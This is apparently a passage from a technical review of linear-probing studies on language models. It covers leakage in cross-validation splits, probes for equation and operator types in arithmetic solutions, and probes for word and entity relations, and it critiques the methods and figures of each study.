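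| All texts with the same numbers | New numbers | Phrases, templates |
| All pairs containing a given word | New words | Templates |
| All texts set in one context | A new context | Mathematical notation |

To claim that a probe detects perimeter equations in general, a researcher needs more evidence than the second row provides. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out one type of scenario at a time, which gives eight folds. It also trains separate probes on the Chinese and English versions of its data, because otherwise the training data could contain a translation of a test scenario, which would be a near-copy. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which compares human-written and model-written texts, groups each author's texts with the machine-written texts matched to that author. The human and machine texts in a group have opposite labels, so splitting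 a group between training and test data could have produced the below-chance effect.

Holding out a paraphrase doesn't hold out its phrases, numbers or names, because other paraphrases use them too. If 40 paraphrases are split into five folds of eight and two of them share a phrase, there is an 82% chance (32 in 39) that one is in training when the other is tested. If nine share a phrase, they can't all fit in one fold, so at least one is always in training when another is tested. *Concept Probing in Large LLMs* builds its 200 paraphrases per problem from only five sets of numbers and five sets of variable names, so a held-out paraphrase usually contains numbers and names that are also in the training data.

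*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) encountered this limit when classifying purchase descriptions. Keeping identical descriptions on the same side of the train-test split reduced accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points in 24 comparisons, but near-duplicates and shared brand names still appeared on both sides. Even the grouped scores may therefore somewhat overstate accuracy on new purchases.

Word pairs need special care, since a word such as "animal" can belong to many pairs, and a probe that has learned its usual role can label a new pair without comparing the two words. Omer Levy and colleagues named this lexical memorisation in 2015. They found that classifiers trained on word vectors to recognise relations of this kind did much worse once the training and test pairs had no words in common. The form of a linear classifier is partly responsible. If it receives the vectors $x$ and $y$ of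 the two words side by side, its score is

$$w_x \cdot x + w_y \cdot y + b$$

which rates each word separately and contains no term that compares them. (A probe on a language model's hidden states is less restricted, because attention may already have combined the two words.)

Keeping training and test words separate, as Diera and Scherp do, means discarding many pairs. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the words to training and 20% to testing, about 64% of the pairs have both words in training and 4% have both in testing. The remaining 32% have one word in each set and must be discarded. GroupKFold can't solve this by itself, because pairs that share words form chains: (dog, animal) connects to (cat, animal), which connects to (cat, kitten), and so on until most of the dataset is a single group.

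### One causal question in five templates

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) directly tested whether a probe carries over from one wording to another. They studied causal direction, meaning which of two events causes the other. Their 80 questions had prompts that contradict common sense, such as one describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to recover the answer the prompt supports. They wrote each question in five templates, which were the original, a short version, a passive version, a Chinese version and an indirect version.

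A probe trained and tested within a single template scored between 0.963 and 1.000 at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. These scores come from cross-validation that kept each prompt and its reversed counterpart in the same fold. Ding and Zhang then took a probe fitted on one template and applied it to the others without retraining:

| Trained on | Original | Short | Passive | Chinese | Indirect |
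|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.956 | 0.838 | 0.688 | 0.781 |
| Short | 0.838 | – | 0.500 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Passive | 0.500 | 0.631 | – | 0.500 | 0.938 |
| Chinese | 0.550 | 0.806 | 0.562 | – | 0.569 |
| Indirect | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.450 | – |

The average is 0.672, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some transfers work well, such as from the original to the short version, but no probe works well on all four other templates. The 80 questions are the same throughout, so the drop must come from the change of wording. Grouping by question could not have revealed this, nor could grouping by paraphrase if all the paraphrases had followed one template.

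Ding and Zhang conclude that the direction the probe finds depends on the template. Their evidence is good, but it doesn't rule out a direction that would work for all five templates. A probe trained on one template can rely on features peculiar to it, so training on four templates and testing on the fifth would be a fairer test. Also, four of the 20 scores are exactly 0.500, which is what a probe scores on balanced classes if it always predicts the same class. This can happen when a new template shifts all the hidden states past the probe's threshold, even if the direction still separates the two classes. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would distinguish a bad threshold from a bad direction.

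In another experiment, they held out whole families of prompts with different causal structures. Probes scored 1.000 on three of them: prompts with only a correlation, prompts where a third factor causes both events, and prompts whose causal wording contradicts the evidence. They then held out two other families, which have identical observational statistics and differ only in what the prompt says about an intervention. The probe's accuracy fell to 0.083 on the family with a direct cause. The training set contained no paraphrases of these prompts. The probe had apparently relied on cues that predicted the wrong answer in the new family. The model answered all of these prompts correctly, so the probe's failure isn't evidence that the model lacked the information.

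### Choosing a layer and estimating the error

Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates the result, so researchers should choose it using only the training folds. For each outer fold, they run a second grouped cross-validation on the training data, pick the layer with the best average score, refit the probe at that layer on all the training data, and then score it on the held-out fold. The same inner loop can choose the penalty strength. The inner loop needs grouping too, because *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* warns that accuracy on a leaky split is useless for choosing a layer, since it partly measures how well the probe recognises pairs.

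A second transfer test by Ding and Zhang shows how much the choice of layer can matter. They trained probes on CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions about real things, and tested them on CounterBench, where the questions use invented words. Layer 24 transferred best, with accuracies of 0.844 and 0.913 on two parts of CounterBench. Layer 16 had the highest cross-validated score on CLadder, but its transfer accuracies were only 0.506 and 0.606. The CLadder scores were between 0.975 and 0.994 from layer 4 to layer 24, so they were of very little use for predicting which layer would generalise. A researcher who chose the layer from the training data alone would have reported that transfer nearly failed. Ding and Zhang state that they picked layer 24 after seeing the transfer results, and they report both layers.

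Groups also affect the uncertainty of a score. In the coin-flip example there are 200 predictions but only 40 independent labels. If each group has $m$ members and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the accuracy is larger than for independent examples by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

When five siblings are always right or wrong together, this factor is 5, and the standard error at 50% accuracy rises from 3.5 to 7.9 percentage points. An accuracy of 60% is 2.8 of the smaller standard errors above chance, which looks convincing, but only 1.3 of the larger ones, which could easily be luck.

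Resampling groups is a simple way to account for this. The researcher draws 40 paraphrases at random with replacement, computes the accuracy over all five predictions for each, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these accuracies is the confidence interval. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) resamples questions this way because several answers to the same question are not independent. When each paraphrase has one label, significance tests should likewise shuffle the labels between whole paraphrases.

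### When a label always comes with the same words

Grouping can't help if the category and some feature of the text coincide throughout the dataset. If every perimeter equation follows the word "perimeter" and no area equation does, this is true in every fold, however the researcher forms the groups. A probe that detects the word gets a perfect score on new paraphrases, numbers and contexts.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), linear probes perfectly separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means inferring the best explanation), but the examples of each type came from a different dataset with its own format. After the study removed the variation associated with format from the hidden states, the probes' accuracy fell to chance. This result undermines the claim that the probes detected reasoning type. It doesn't prove that models have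 no representation of reasoning type, because type and format always went together in these data, so removing one would also remove much of the other.

The only real solution is to use data in which the two don't always occur together. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trained its probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth. They still detected it, so they can't have relied entirely on signs specific to each type. Ding and Zhang changed the causal vocabulary of their prompts while keeping the causal structure. Their probe accepted all 20 prompts that described a direct cause without causal verbs, and rejected all 20 in which the claim "a causes b" contradicted the stated evidence. The probe therefore probably doesn't just detect causal words. Yet on an older template, it also accepted 55% of the prompts that described only a correlation, and every prompt in which a third factor caused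 both events. Ding and Zhang attribute these errors to an ambiguity in the template, which they then replaced.

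## Can operators and equation types be read from small models, and at which layers?

A linear probe can read the equation type almost perfectly from two small models by a quarter of the way through their layers. This result comes from Hongchao Zhang's project page, *Concept Probing in Large LLMs*, which has not been peer reviewed. Zhang also concludes that these models get word problems wrong for reasons other than misrepresenting the problem. The high probe scores are plausible, but they don't establish that conclusion.

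### Right and wrong solutions to the same prompt

Zhang tested Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B on the fence problem and on a problem that asks how fast a ball dropped from a given height hits the ground. Each problem had 200 paraphrases, which varied the variable names, the setting and the numbers. Zhang sampled 32 solutions per paraphrase from each model at a temperature of 0.7. A script marked a solution as correct if its final answer was within 1% of the true value for the fence problem, or 2% for the ball problem.

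When a paraphrase produced both correct and incorrect solutions, Zhang kept one of each. Both solutions in a pair answer the same prompt, so a difference between them can't come from one prompt being harder. Phi-2 yielded 191 pairs for the fence and 200 for the ball, and Qwen yielded 195 and 46. The 46 is too low because the script rejected correct answers in formats it didn't recognise. According to Zhang, 82% of the samples it rejected as off-topic contained such an answer.

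Zhang then ran the models over the finished solutions and trained logistic-regression probes on the hidden states at the operators. The fence problem has three categories (perimeter, area and bound). The ball problem has two, a kinematic equation (presumably v² = 2gh) and a square-root form (v = √(2gh)). Correct and incorrect solutions had separate probes, all scored with 5-fold GroupKFold by paraphrase. The macro-F1 scores were:

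| Model and problem | Solutions | Layer 0 | ¼ depth | ½ depth | ¾ depth | Last layer | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, fence | correct | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1,086 |
| Phi-2, fence | incorrect | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1,161 |
| Phi-2, ball | correct | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 699 |
| Phi-2, ball | incorrect | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 763 |
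| Qwen, fence | correct | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 788 |
| Qwen, fence | incorrect | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 867 |
| Qwen, ball | correct | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 170 |
| Qwen, ball | incorrect | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 83 |

The last column presumably counts operators, about two to six per solution. In a related experiment on the fence problem, a probe on Phi-2 reached about 0.98 from layer 4 onward. Zhang also tried steering Phi-2 toward perimeter equations, with limited success.

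### What the rise after layer 0 can mean

Phi-2 has 32 layers and Zhang counts 33, so layer 0 must be the embeddings. Neither model adds a position embedding at that layer, so a probe there can only use the symbol's identity.

On the ball problem, that seems to have been no help at all. If a probe always names the same one of two categories, and that category makes up a share $p$ of the data, its macro-F1 is

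$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2p}{1+p} + 0\right) = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

For shares between 54% and 75%, this gives 0.35 to 0.43, the range in the table. On the fence problem, a probe that always names the same one of three categories can't score above 0.33, but the actual scores were 0.53 to 0.62. The symbols themselves must have revealed part of the answer, probably because perimeter equations contain a "+" and area equations don't.

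By quarter depth, attention has added information from the preceding text, but the probe might need very little of it. If a solution contains "v² =" or "v =", the token just before the "=" is enough to tell the two ball equations apart. Similarly, "A =" identifies an area equation. The high scores therefore show that the models carry some context to the operator, but that context could be a neighbouring symbol. They don't show that the model had selected an equation before writing it.

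Zhang does not report two controls that would help to separate these explanations. A classifier that sees only the few tokens before each operator would show how well the nearby text predicts the operator, and probing an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the score depends on training. Zhang also does not report a probe on the last token before the equation begins, which would be a better test of planning because no part of the equation has appeared yet.

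Text that a model has already written can mislead researchers in other ways too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a probe that seemed to predict, before the model gave its answer, whether that answer would be correct. The probe used hidden states from the text before the final-answer line, but an audit found that this text already stated the correct conclusion in 871 of 1,557 solutions (56%).

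*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tests whether a model works out an intermediate value before it starts writing its reasoning. In one prompt format, replacing hidden states in the problem text with those from another problem did not change the intermediate value in any of 40 pairs. The model restated the relevant equation in its reasoning and computed the value from it. A probe on the restated equation could easily score well even if the model had not computed the value beforehand.

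The training and test data may also share prompts. Five sets of variable names, four or five settings and five sets of numbers give at most 125 combinations, but there are 200 prompts per problem. Either the prompts vary in some other way, or at least 75 of them repeat an earlier combination. Zhang compares fence prompts in which two variables swap roles, and with four settings, two role assignments would make exactly 200 prompts. But there is no role-swap result for the ball problem, so this wouldn't explain its 200. If identical prompts have different group numbers, GroupKFold can put them in different folds, and with five folds this would happen to a pair of duplicates about 80% of the time. Grouping prompts by combination would keep duplicates in the same fold.

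### Do wrong solutions differ inside the model?

Before running the probes, Zhang registered three hypotheses about where errors come from: that the model confuses the roles of the variables, that it loses the concepts behind their names, and that it loses the equation type. Each predicts a lower score on incorrect solutions.

Zhang clustered the hidden states of the variables and compared the clusters with the variables' roles. Agreement was highest at the embeddings (0.32 to 0.65) and fell to between 0.08 and 0.25 by the last layer, which suggests that it mostly reflected the tokens. Zhang also measured how much a variable's vector changes between paraphrases. In the last layer, renaming a variable changed its vector more than swapping its role did. In Phi-2, the cosine similarity was 0.64 after renaming and 0.75 after swapping roles. Correct and incorrect solutions differed by no more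 than 0.02 on either test.

Zhang rejects all three hypotheses and concludes that the errors arise "downstream of the residual stream", in arithmetic, value binding or final decoding. For equation type, the stated evidence is that scores for correct and incorrect solutions never differ by more than 0.03. In the table, however, Qwen's scores on the fence problem at half depth differ by 0.04, with 0.94 for correct solutions and 0.98 for incorrect ones. Because the incorrect solutions score higher, this discrepancy doesn't support the idea that wrong solutions lose the equation type.

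A more serious weakness is that the correct and incorrect solutions have separate probes. Suppose that perimeter and area equations had swapped places in the hidden states of the incorrect solutions. Each probe would learn its own arrangement and score 1.00, but a later layer that reads perimeter equations from a fixed direction would get area equations instead. Training a probe on correct solutions and testing it on incorrect ones would reveal the swap. The correct and incorrect solutions to each paraphrase would have to stay in the same fold.

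The labels also limit the test because they apparently describe the equation the model wrote, which may not be the one the problem called for. Probe scores can therefore be high even when the model has misunderstood the problem. For example, if a model writes a perimeter equation where it needs an area equation, and the probe reads "perimeter" from its hidden states, the probe is scored as correct.

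The third gap is that none of the three tests checks whether the hidden states contain the right numbers, and an equation of the right type can still have the wrong ones. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied this in Gemma 2 2B with 800 three-digit additions, half of which the model got wrong. They trained probes at the "=" sign to predict the first digit of the model's answer and the first digit of the correct answer. In the last layers, logistic regression predicted each with over 90% accuracy. Error detectors, several of which only checked whether two such probes disagreed, mostly exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

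The operands were already readable at layer 5 (with 88% to 100% accuracy per digit), but the correct sum only became readable much later, which suggests that the probes were not adding the numbers themselves. Sun and colleagues cautiously suggest that the probes refine partial information about the sum that the model does not fully use.

They also tested error detectors on written-out solutions to word problems that need only addition, and the detectors still reached 80% to 90%. Because every step is an addition, a probe for the operation would find no difference between correct and incorrect steps, even though their hidden states differ. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes such errors mainly to wrong carries, so a digit that is one too low probably means the model lost a carry.

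These results make it hard to argue that arithmetic errors arise "downstream of the residual stream", where only the final conversion into probabilities takes place. Attention and the MLPs add their results back to the stream, so an error such as a wrong product or a missing carry should appear there for the next layer to use.

Zhang's matched pairs would suit a more direct test, training a probe to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did this for logic questions in a model with 2.6 billion parameters. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not yet stated an answer. In 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same question, it scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. A fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the signal is visible in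 the text. The result for mathematical word problems was inconclusive, but the logic result shows that correct and incorrect solutions can differ early, in ways that a probe for equation type would miss.

### Operation types in GSM8K solutions

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) probed for the operation (addition, subtraction or multiplication) in each step of solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They trained logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of each step and report accuracies of 81.8% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 74.2% for Gemma-2-9B and 71.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

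By the end of a step, the operator is usually already in the text. In one of the paper's examples, "She has 15 × 2 = 30 eggs", the probe could succeed if attention had merely copied the "×" forward. An accuracy of 71% to 82% is modest for such a task, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common operation occurs.

Ye and colleagues used a random 80/20 split with a fixed seed and don't state whether they kept steps from the same problem together. If they assigned steps independently, most test steps came from problems that also had steps in the training data. This overlap may not have raised the scores, because steps of one solution often use different operations. Repeating the evaluation with a split by problem would show whether it did.

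### Which operation comes first?

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, tested whether Llama 3.2-3B encodes the order of operations, such as multiplying before adding in 2 + 3 × 3. They generated 8,547 expressions with three operands from 1 to 9 and two operators, in six forms with and without parentheses, and kept the 4,401 that the model answered correctly. They then trained a logistic-regression probe to predict from the hidden state at an operator whether its operation comes first or second. The probe was 100% accurate on a held-out 20% of the data using hidden states from layer 0, which in this study means the first layer, including its attention.

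This result is less impressive than it sounds. Multiplication or division comes first in four of the six forms, so if the forms are equally common, the symbol alone is enough for 67% accuracy. With causal attention, the hidden state at the first operator also depends only on the text up to that point. Nine possible operands, four operators and an optional opening parenthesis allow at most 72 different states, so a random split of thousands of expressions puts identical states in both the training and the test data.

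The perfect score is also puzzling. The expressions 2\*(3+4) and 2\*3+4 are identical up to the "\*", but the multiplication is done second in one and first in the other. If "\*" is a token of its own, its hidden state is the same in both, and no probe can classify both correctly. With all six forms equally common, the highest possible accuracy would then be 11 in 12, or about 92%. Either the probe's data left out some forms, or the tokenizer merged "\*(" into one token, which would reveal the parenthesis. The paper's illustration contrasts (2+3)\*4 with (2\*3)+4. In both, the operator on the left is applied first, so a probe only has to detect which operator the hidden state belongs to.

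Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also swapped selected dimensions between the hidden states at the two operators. In 2 + 3 × 3, this could move the model's answer from 11 towards 15, the result of working left to right. Swapping the operators themselves would give 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, so the effect isn't explained simply by the model reading each operator in the other's place. But they chose the dimensions by how much each raised the wrong answer's score in the same expression, and they show only two examples. A convincing test would choose dimensions on some expressions and apply them to new ones.

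The calculation happens much later. Between layers 16 and 27, the intermediate result became the model's top candidate for the next token in 2,799 of the 4,401 expressions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, found a similar order in Qwen2.5-14B. Information about the operands faded at their own positions around layer 30 of 48, and the results began to appear at the last token around layer 31. Multiplication and division each used a separate cluster of attention heads, while addition and subtraction shared one.

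### When the operator is only implied

The operator is written in the input, so all of these probes may only be detecting the text. Older work examines the last token of a question, where the model has to combine the operator with the numbers.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, were among the first to trace this process by intervention. They gave GPT-J (6 billion parameters) pairs of questions with the same two numbers but different operations, such as a sum and a product. They replaced the output of one MLP or attention block in one run with its output from the other, and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers shifted. Three sites mattered: early MLPs at the operator word, attention in the middle layers at the last token, and later MLPs at the last token, with a peak at layers 19 and 20. They infer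 that attention carries the operator and the operands to the end of the question, where the MLPs compute the result.

The later MLPs seem to contribute mainly the result. They accounted for 31.4% of the MLPs' total effect when the operator changed, but changing the operator also changes the result, so this isn't evidence that they represent the operator. In a separate experiment with different operands, their share was 40.2% when the results differed and 4.4% when the results matched.

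Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, used problems in which a verb such as "buys" or "eats" implies the operation. They compared the hidden state at the last token with the model's output vectors for words such as "+" and "add". In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, the operator appeared at this token around layers 13 and 14 and the operands at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18. Copying the layer 13 or 14 state from an addition problem into a subtraction problem made the sum of the subtraction problem's numbers more likely, which is good evidence that the model uses this information. An implied operation therefore becomes readable at the end of a problem about 40% of the way through the model, later than the equation type does at a written operator.

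Cheng and colleagues also found that models made to answer immediately were better at writing the right expression than at calculating its value, which fits Zhang's view that arithmetic is the main obstacle. But Llama-3 8B wrote the right expression for only 45.7% of GSM8K problems whose numbers were replaced with letters, so it often failed before the arithmetic.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, describe errors that do come from choosing the wrong operations. Their main model, Llama-3.3-70B, is far larger than the others here, but they report similar stages in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B. They probed the hidden state just before the final answer, and no problem template appeared in both the training and test data. Operators became easier to read around layer 22 of 80, as the names in the story became harder to read.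 The operands appeared at layer 40 and the answer in the late layers.

Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem often made the model fail. Qu and Gomes copied hidden states between runs and traced these failures to layers 22 to 36, where the model settles on its operations. Amplifying attention heads that counteracted the wrong plan corrected about half of the failures. A model that makes this mistake in a written solution may subtract a number it should have ignored, and a probe at the minus sign would correctly detect subtraction.

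## Can relations between words and between entities be read?

A pair such as "dog" and "animal" lacks the operators that reveal much of an equation's type, so a probe has to rely on the words themselves and whatever the model has computed about them. Diera and Scherp found that a linear probe recognised 98% of antonym pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, but that probing worked much less well for synonyms and in smaller models. Results vary even more for relations between named entities. A probe can recognise some of these relations almost perfectly, but gets others, such as "mother" or "spouse", wrong more than half the time.

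### Word pairs from WordNet

Diera and Scherp took their pairs from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and records how the groups relate. They drew 1,000 pairs at random for each of the four relations, added 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put every pair into three templates. They trained on 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest.

No lemma (the dictionary form of a word) appears in both the training and test sets, so a probe trained on "dog" won't be tested on "dogs". This precaution can greatly affect measured accuracy. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* reports that the 2020 probe for hypernyms in BERT was over 90% accurate when only the hypernym was new to it, but less than 60% accurate, not far above chance, when both words were new.

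The table gives the probe's accuracy on the residual stream at the best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets:

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.68 (0.65) | 0.73 (0.68) | 0.98 (0.91) |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 (0.55) | 0.64 (0.59) | 0.84 (0.80) |
| Hypernymy | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.56 (0.52) | 0.75 (0.66) |
| Synonymy | 0.49 (0.46) | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.74 (0.72) |
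| Unrelated | 0.55 (0.49) | 0.68 (0.62) | 0.93 (0.86) |

Each score is presumably the share of that class's pairs that the probe labels correctly, so guessing would score 0.20, and even the weakest result is well above that. In Llama, synonymy scores the same as hypernymy at the best layer and higher on average, although Diera and Scherp call synonymy the hardest relation in all three models. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.03 either way, but they are too narrow if Diera and Scherp resampled sentences independently, because the 600 test sentences per class come from only 200 pairs, each used in three templates.

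### Why antonyms might be easy

Antonyms should be difficult for a language model because they appear in similar contexts. "Happy" and "sad" both describe people, feelings and days, so a model that learns words from their contexts will tend to represent them similarly. Diera and Scherp compared cosine similarities within and between groups of synonyms and antonyms, and found almost no difference after the embeddings, except a slight one in Llama's final layer. They conclude that the relation is encoded in specific activations that overall similarity misses. This is plausible, but the comparison between cosine similarity and the probe isn't quite even, because a few dimensions with large values can dominate a cosine, whereas the probe standardises every dimension first.

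The probe may also have used the spelling of the words. Many English antonyms differ by a prefix, like "able" and "unable". Separating lemmas doesn't prevent a probe from learning this, since the same prefixes occur in new words. The probe may have used parts of speech too. Only nouns and verbs have hypernyms in WordNet, so a probe that recognises an adjective can rule out two of the five classes. Diera and Scherp don't report results for a probe on the embeddings or a classifier that uses only spelling, either of which would help measure these shortcuts.

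*Relation Geometry* obtained much lower scores from the same Llama model, also without shared lemmas. It used only nouns and took the two words of each pair from separate sentences, so attention could not compare them. Its probe had a matrix $W_r$ for each relation and computed the score

$$z_r = e_w^{\top} W_r\, e_v$$

from the final-layer vectors $e_w$ and $e_v$ of the two words. Unlike a linear probe on two vectors side by side, this one can compare the words. The paper subtracts the F1 score that the same kind of probe gets on random vectors. What remained was 0.25 for hypernyms, 0.15 for antonyms and 0.10 for synonyms. On antonyms, fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, did about as well (0.16).

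These scores aren't directly comparable with Diera and Scherp's, because the data contained 500,000 unrelated pairs and only 137 pairs of antonymous word senses, and rare classes usually have lower F1 scores. Still, if a probe reads a relation with 98% accuracy in one setting and hardly at all in another, the relation can't be a stable property of the two words' vectors. Llama may compute it only when both words are in the same sentence, or the higher score may depend largely on prefixes and parts of speech.

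### Reversing the words

Hypernymy and hyponymy describe the same link in opposite directions. To test whether the hidden states record the direction, Diera and Scherp reversed the words in their test pairs and swapped the labels, so the hyponym pair (dog, beagle) became the hypernym pair (beagle, dog). Accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.09 on the hypernym pairs and by 0.24 to 0.29 on the hyponym pairs. On unrelated pairs, whose label stays the same, it fell by at most 0.04.

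Llama clearly does encode word order. Its probe labelled 89% of the hyponym pairs correctly in their original order. A probe that ignored order would give the reversed pairs the same labels as before, and so would be right on at most 11% of them, but the actual figure was 65%. (This assumes that both scores come from the same layer. The best layer often differed, but hardly by enough to explain such a gap.)

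Diera and Scherp infer that models favour hypernymy over hyponymy. However, a reversed hyponym pair is a hypernym pair, and Llama's probe recognised only 65% of the reversed pairs, compared with 88% of the pairs from the hypernym list. Both sets have the same relation and direction, so the gap must come from the words in the two lists. One list may contain more general words, and the probe may have learned to use that. Testing every pair in both orders, with both orders also in the training data, would remove this difference. *Relation Geometry* measured how often its probe was right in both orders, and for Llama the result was at most 0.18 above the random control.

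### A nearly flat profile

Diera and Scherp report that the relations peak in the middle layers, but the evidence fits a nearly flat profile better. They summarise each profile by its centre of mass, which is the average layer number when each layer counts in proportion to its accuracy. On a scale from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last, this is

$$c = \frac{1}{L-1} \cdot \frac{A_1 + 2A_2 + \dots + (L-1)A_{L-1}}{A_0 + A_1 + \dots + A_{L-1}}$$

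for a model with $L$ layers, where $A_k$ stands for the probe's accuracy at layer $k$ and the first layer is number 0. It was close to 0.5 for every relation in every model.

Equal accuracy at every layer would also give exactly 0.5. In a 32-layer model, accuracy that rose steadily from 60% at the first layer to 90% at the last would still give less than 0.54. The measure therefore can't distinguish a peak in the middle from no peak. The best layers varied across relations and models, had wide confidence intervals, and scored only 0.02 to 0.09 above the average layer.

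Relations were generally easier to read from the complete residual stream than from the output of attention or the MLP alone. In Llama, probes on MLP output did slightly better than probes on attention output, while in the smaller models the two were about equal. Hyponymy was an exception in the smaller models, where probes on attention output did better than those on the residual stream.

### New templates

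Diera and Scherp also tested their Llama probes on an unseen template ("A occurs with B") and on the bare word pair. Mean accuracy fell from 0.72 on the original templates to 0.47 on the new one and 0.55 on the bare pairs, so the probes had partly learned the templates. (The averages in the table above come to 0.79, not 0.72, and Diera and Scherp don't explain the difference.) Peak accuracy was 0.84 on the original templates, 0.92 on the new one and 0.74 on the bare pairs. They conclude that the relation remains available in the hidden states and that the changed inputs mainly worsen the probes' calibration.

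Oddly, the peak was higher on a template the probes had never seen. If each relation's peak came from its own best layer, as in the main experiment, poor calibration could explain this. Suppose the new template makes the probe at one layer label almost everything as an antonym, and the probe at another layer label almost everything as a hyponym. Antonymy and hyponymy would then both have peaks near 1.0, although neither layer could tell them apart. A better test would choose one layer using the original templates and report its accuracy on all the relations in the new one.

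### Changing the probe's answer with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and reconstructs the hidden state from that list. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than the dimensions of the hidden state. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues these features, lists one from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B that an automatic labelling system describes as words associated with robustness.

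Diera and Scherp used existing autoencoders with 32,768 features each. They trained probes on the features and selected, for each relation, the ones with the largest weights, 256 in Llama and 296 in the smaller models. That is less than 1% of the features. They then ran two tests:

1. For injection, they put a relation's features into unrelated pairs and measured how many more of these the probe assigned to that relation.
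2. For ablation, they set the features to zero in pairs that had the relation and counted how many the probe no longer labelled correctly.

In both tests they ignored the "unrelated" answer and took the probe's preferred relation. These are the results for Llama, as shares of all tested pairs:

| Relation | Gained by injection | Lost by ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Hyponymy | 0.75 | 0.41 |
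| Hypernymy | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Synonymy | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The largest effects were 0.09 for injection and 0.14 for ablation in GPT-2, and 0.25 and 0.21 in Pythia. The same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

At first sight this looks like evidence that Llama depends on these features. But the probe's score for relation $t$ is

$$s_t = b_t + \sum_i w_{t,i}\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and setting a group $S$ of features to zero changes it by

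$$-\sum_{i \in S} w_{t,i}\, z_i$$

This only recalculates the probe's score. The model doesn't process the altered hidden state or produce text from it. Diera and Scherp picked features for their large weights, and such features usually move the score when they are active. Random features have smaller weights on average and are mostly inactive, so their smaller effect on the score was almost certain.

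In Llama, less than 1% of the features is enough to change the probe's answer on most unrelated pairs, even for words the probe hasn't seen. The effects are weak in GPT-2 and Pythia, perhaps because their relations are spread over more features. The autoencoders could also be responsible. They use 32,768 features for every model, but Llama has 4,096 dimensions, while GPT-2 has 768 and Pythia has 512, so they may divide the same information more finely in GPT-2 and Pythia.

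Diera and Scherp also argue that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, because injecting its features had a large effect and removing them a small one. The best evidence is the margin, the relation's lead over its strongest rival. Removing the features reduced the margin by 0.18 standardised units for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy. The shares of pairs that the probe stopped labelling correctly, 0.35 and 0.41, are much closer, and they are hard to compare because the probe can lose only pairs it had labelled correctly before.

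The features did not depend entirely on the original templates. Injection gained 0.48 on the unseen template and 0.70 on bare pairs, compared with 0.72 on the original templates, and ablation had a slightly larger effect on both than it had before. This check is useful because the usual evaluations of sparse autoencoders overlook whether small changes to the input alter the features, as Li, Srinivas and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*.

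Deng, Hu and colleagues did measure the effect on the model's output in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. Removing features for relations such as "capital city" changed the model's answers predictably. Most of the features for more abstract relations were in later layers, whereas the profile for word pairs was flat across layers. However, the tasks differ, because Deng and Hu's model had to produce the related word, while Diera and Scherp's sentences already contain both words.

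### Relations between named entities

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, probed for relations such as which river a bridge crosses or who someone's mother is. They used three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. Their sentences came from FewRel, a dataset that marks two entities in each sentence and labels the relation between them. They used 16 of its relations, with 700 examples each.

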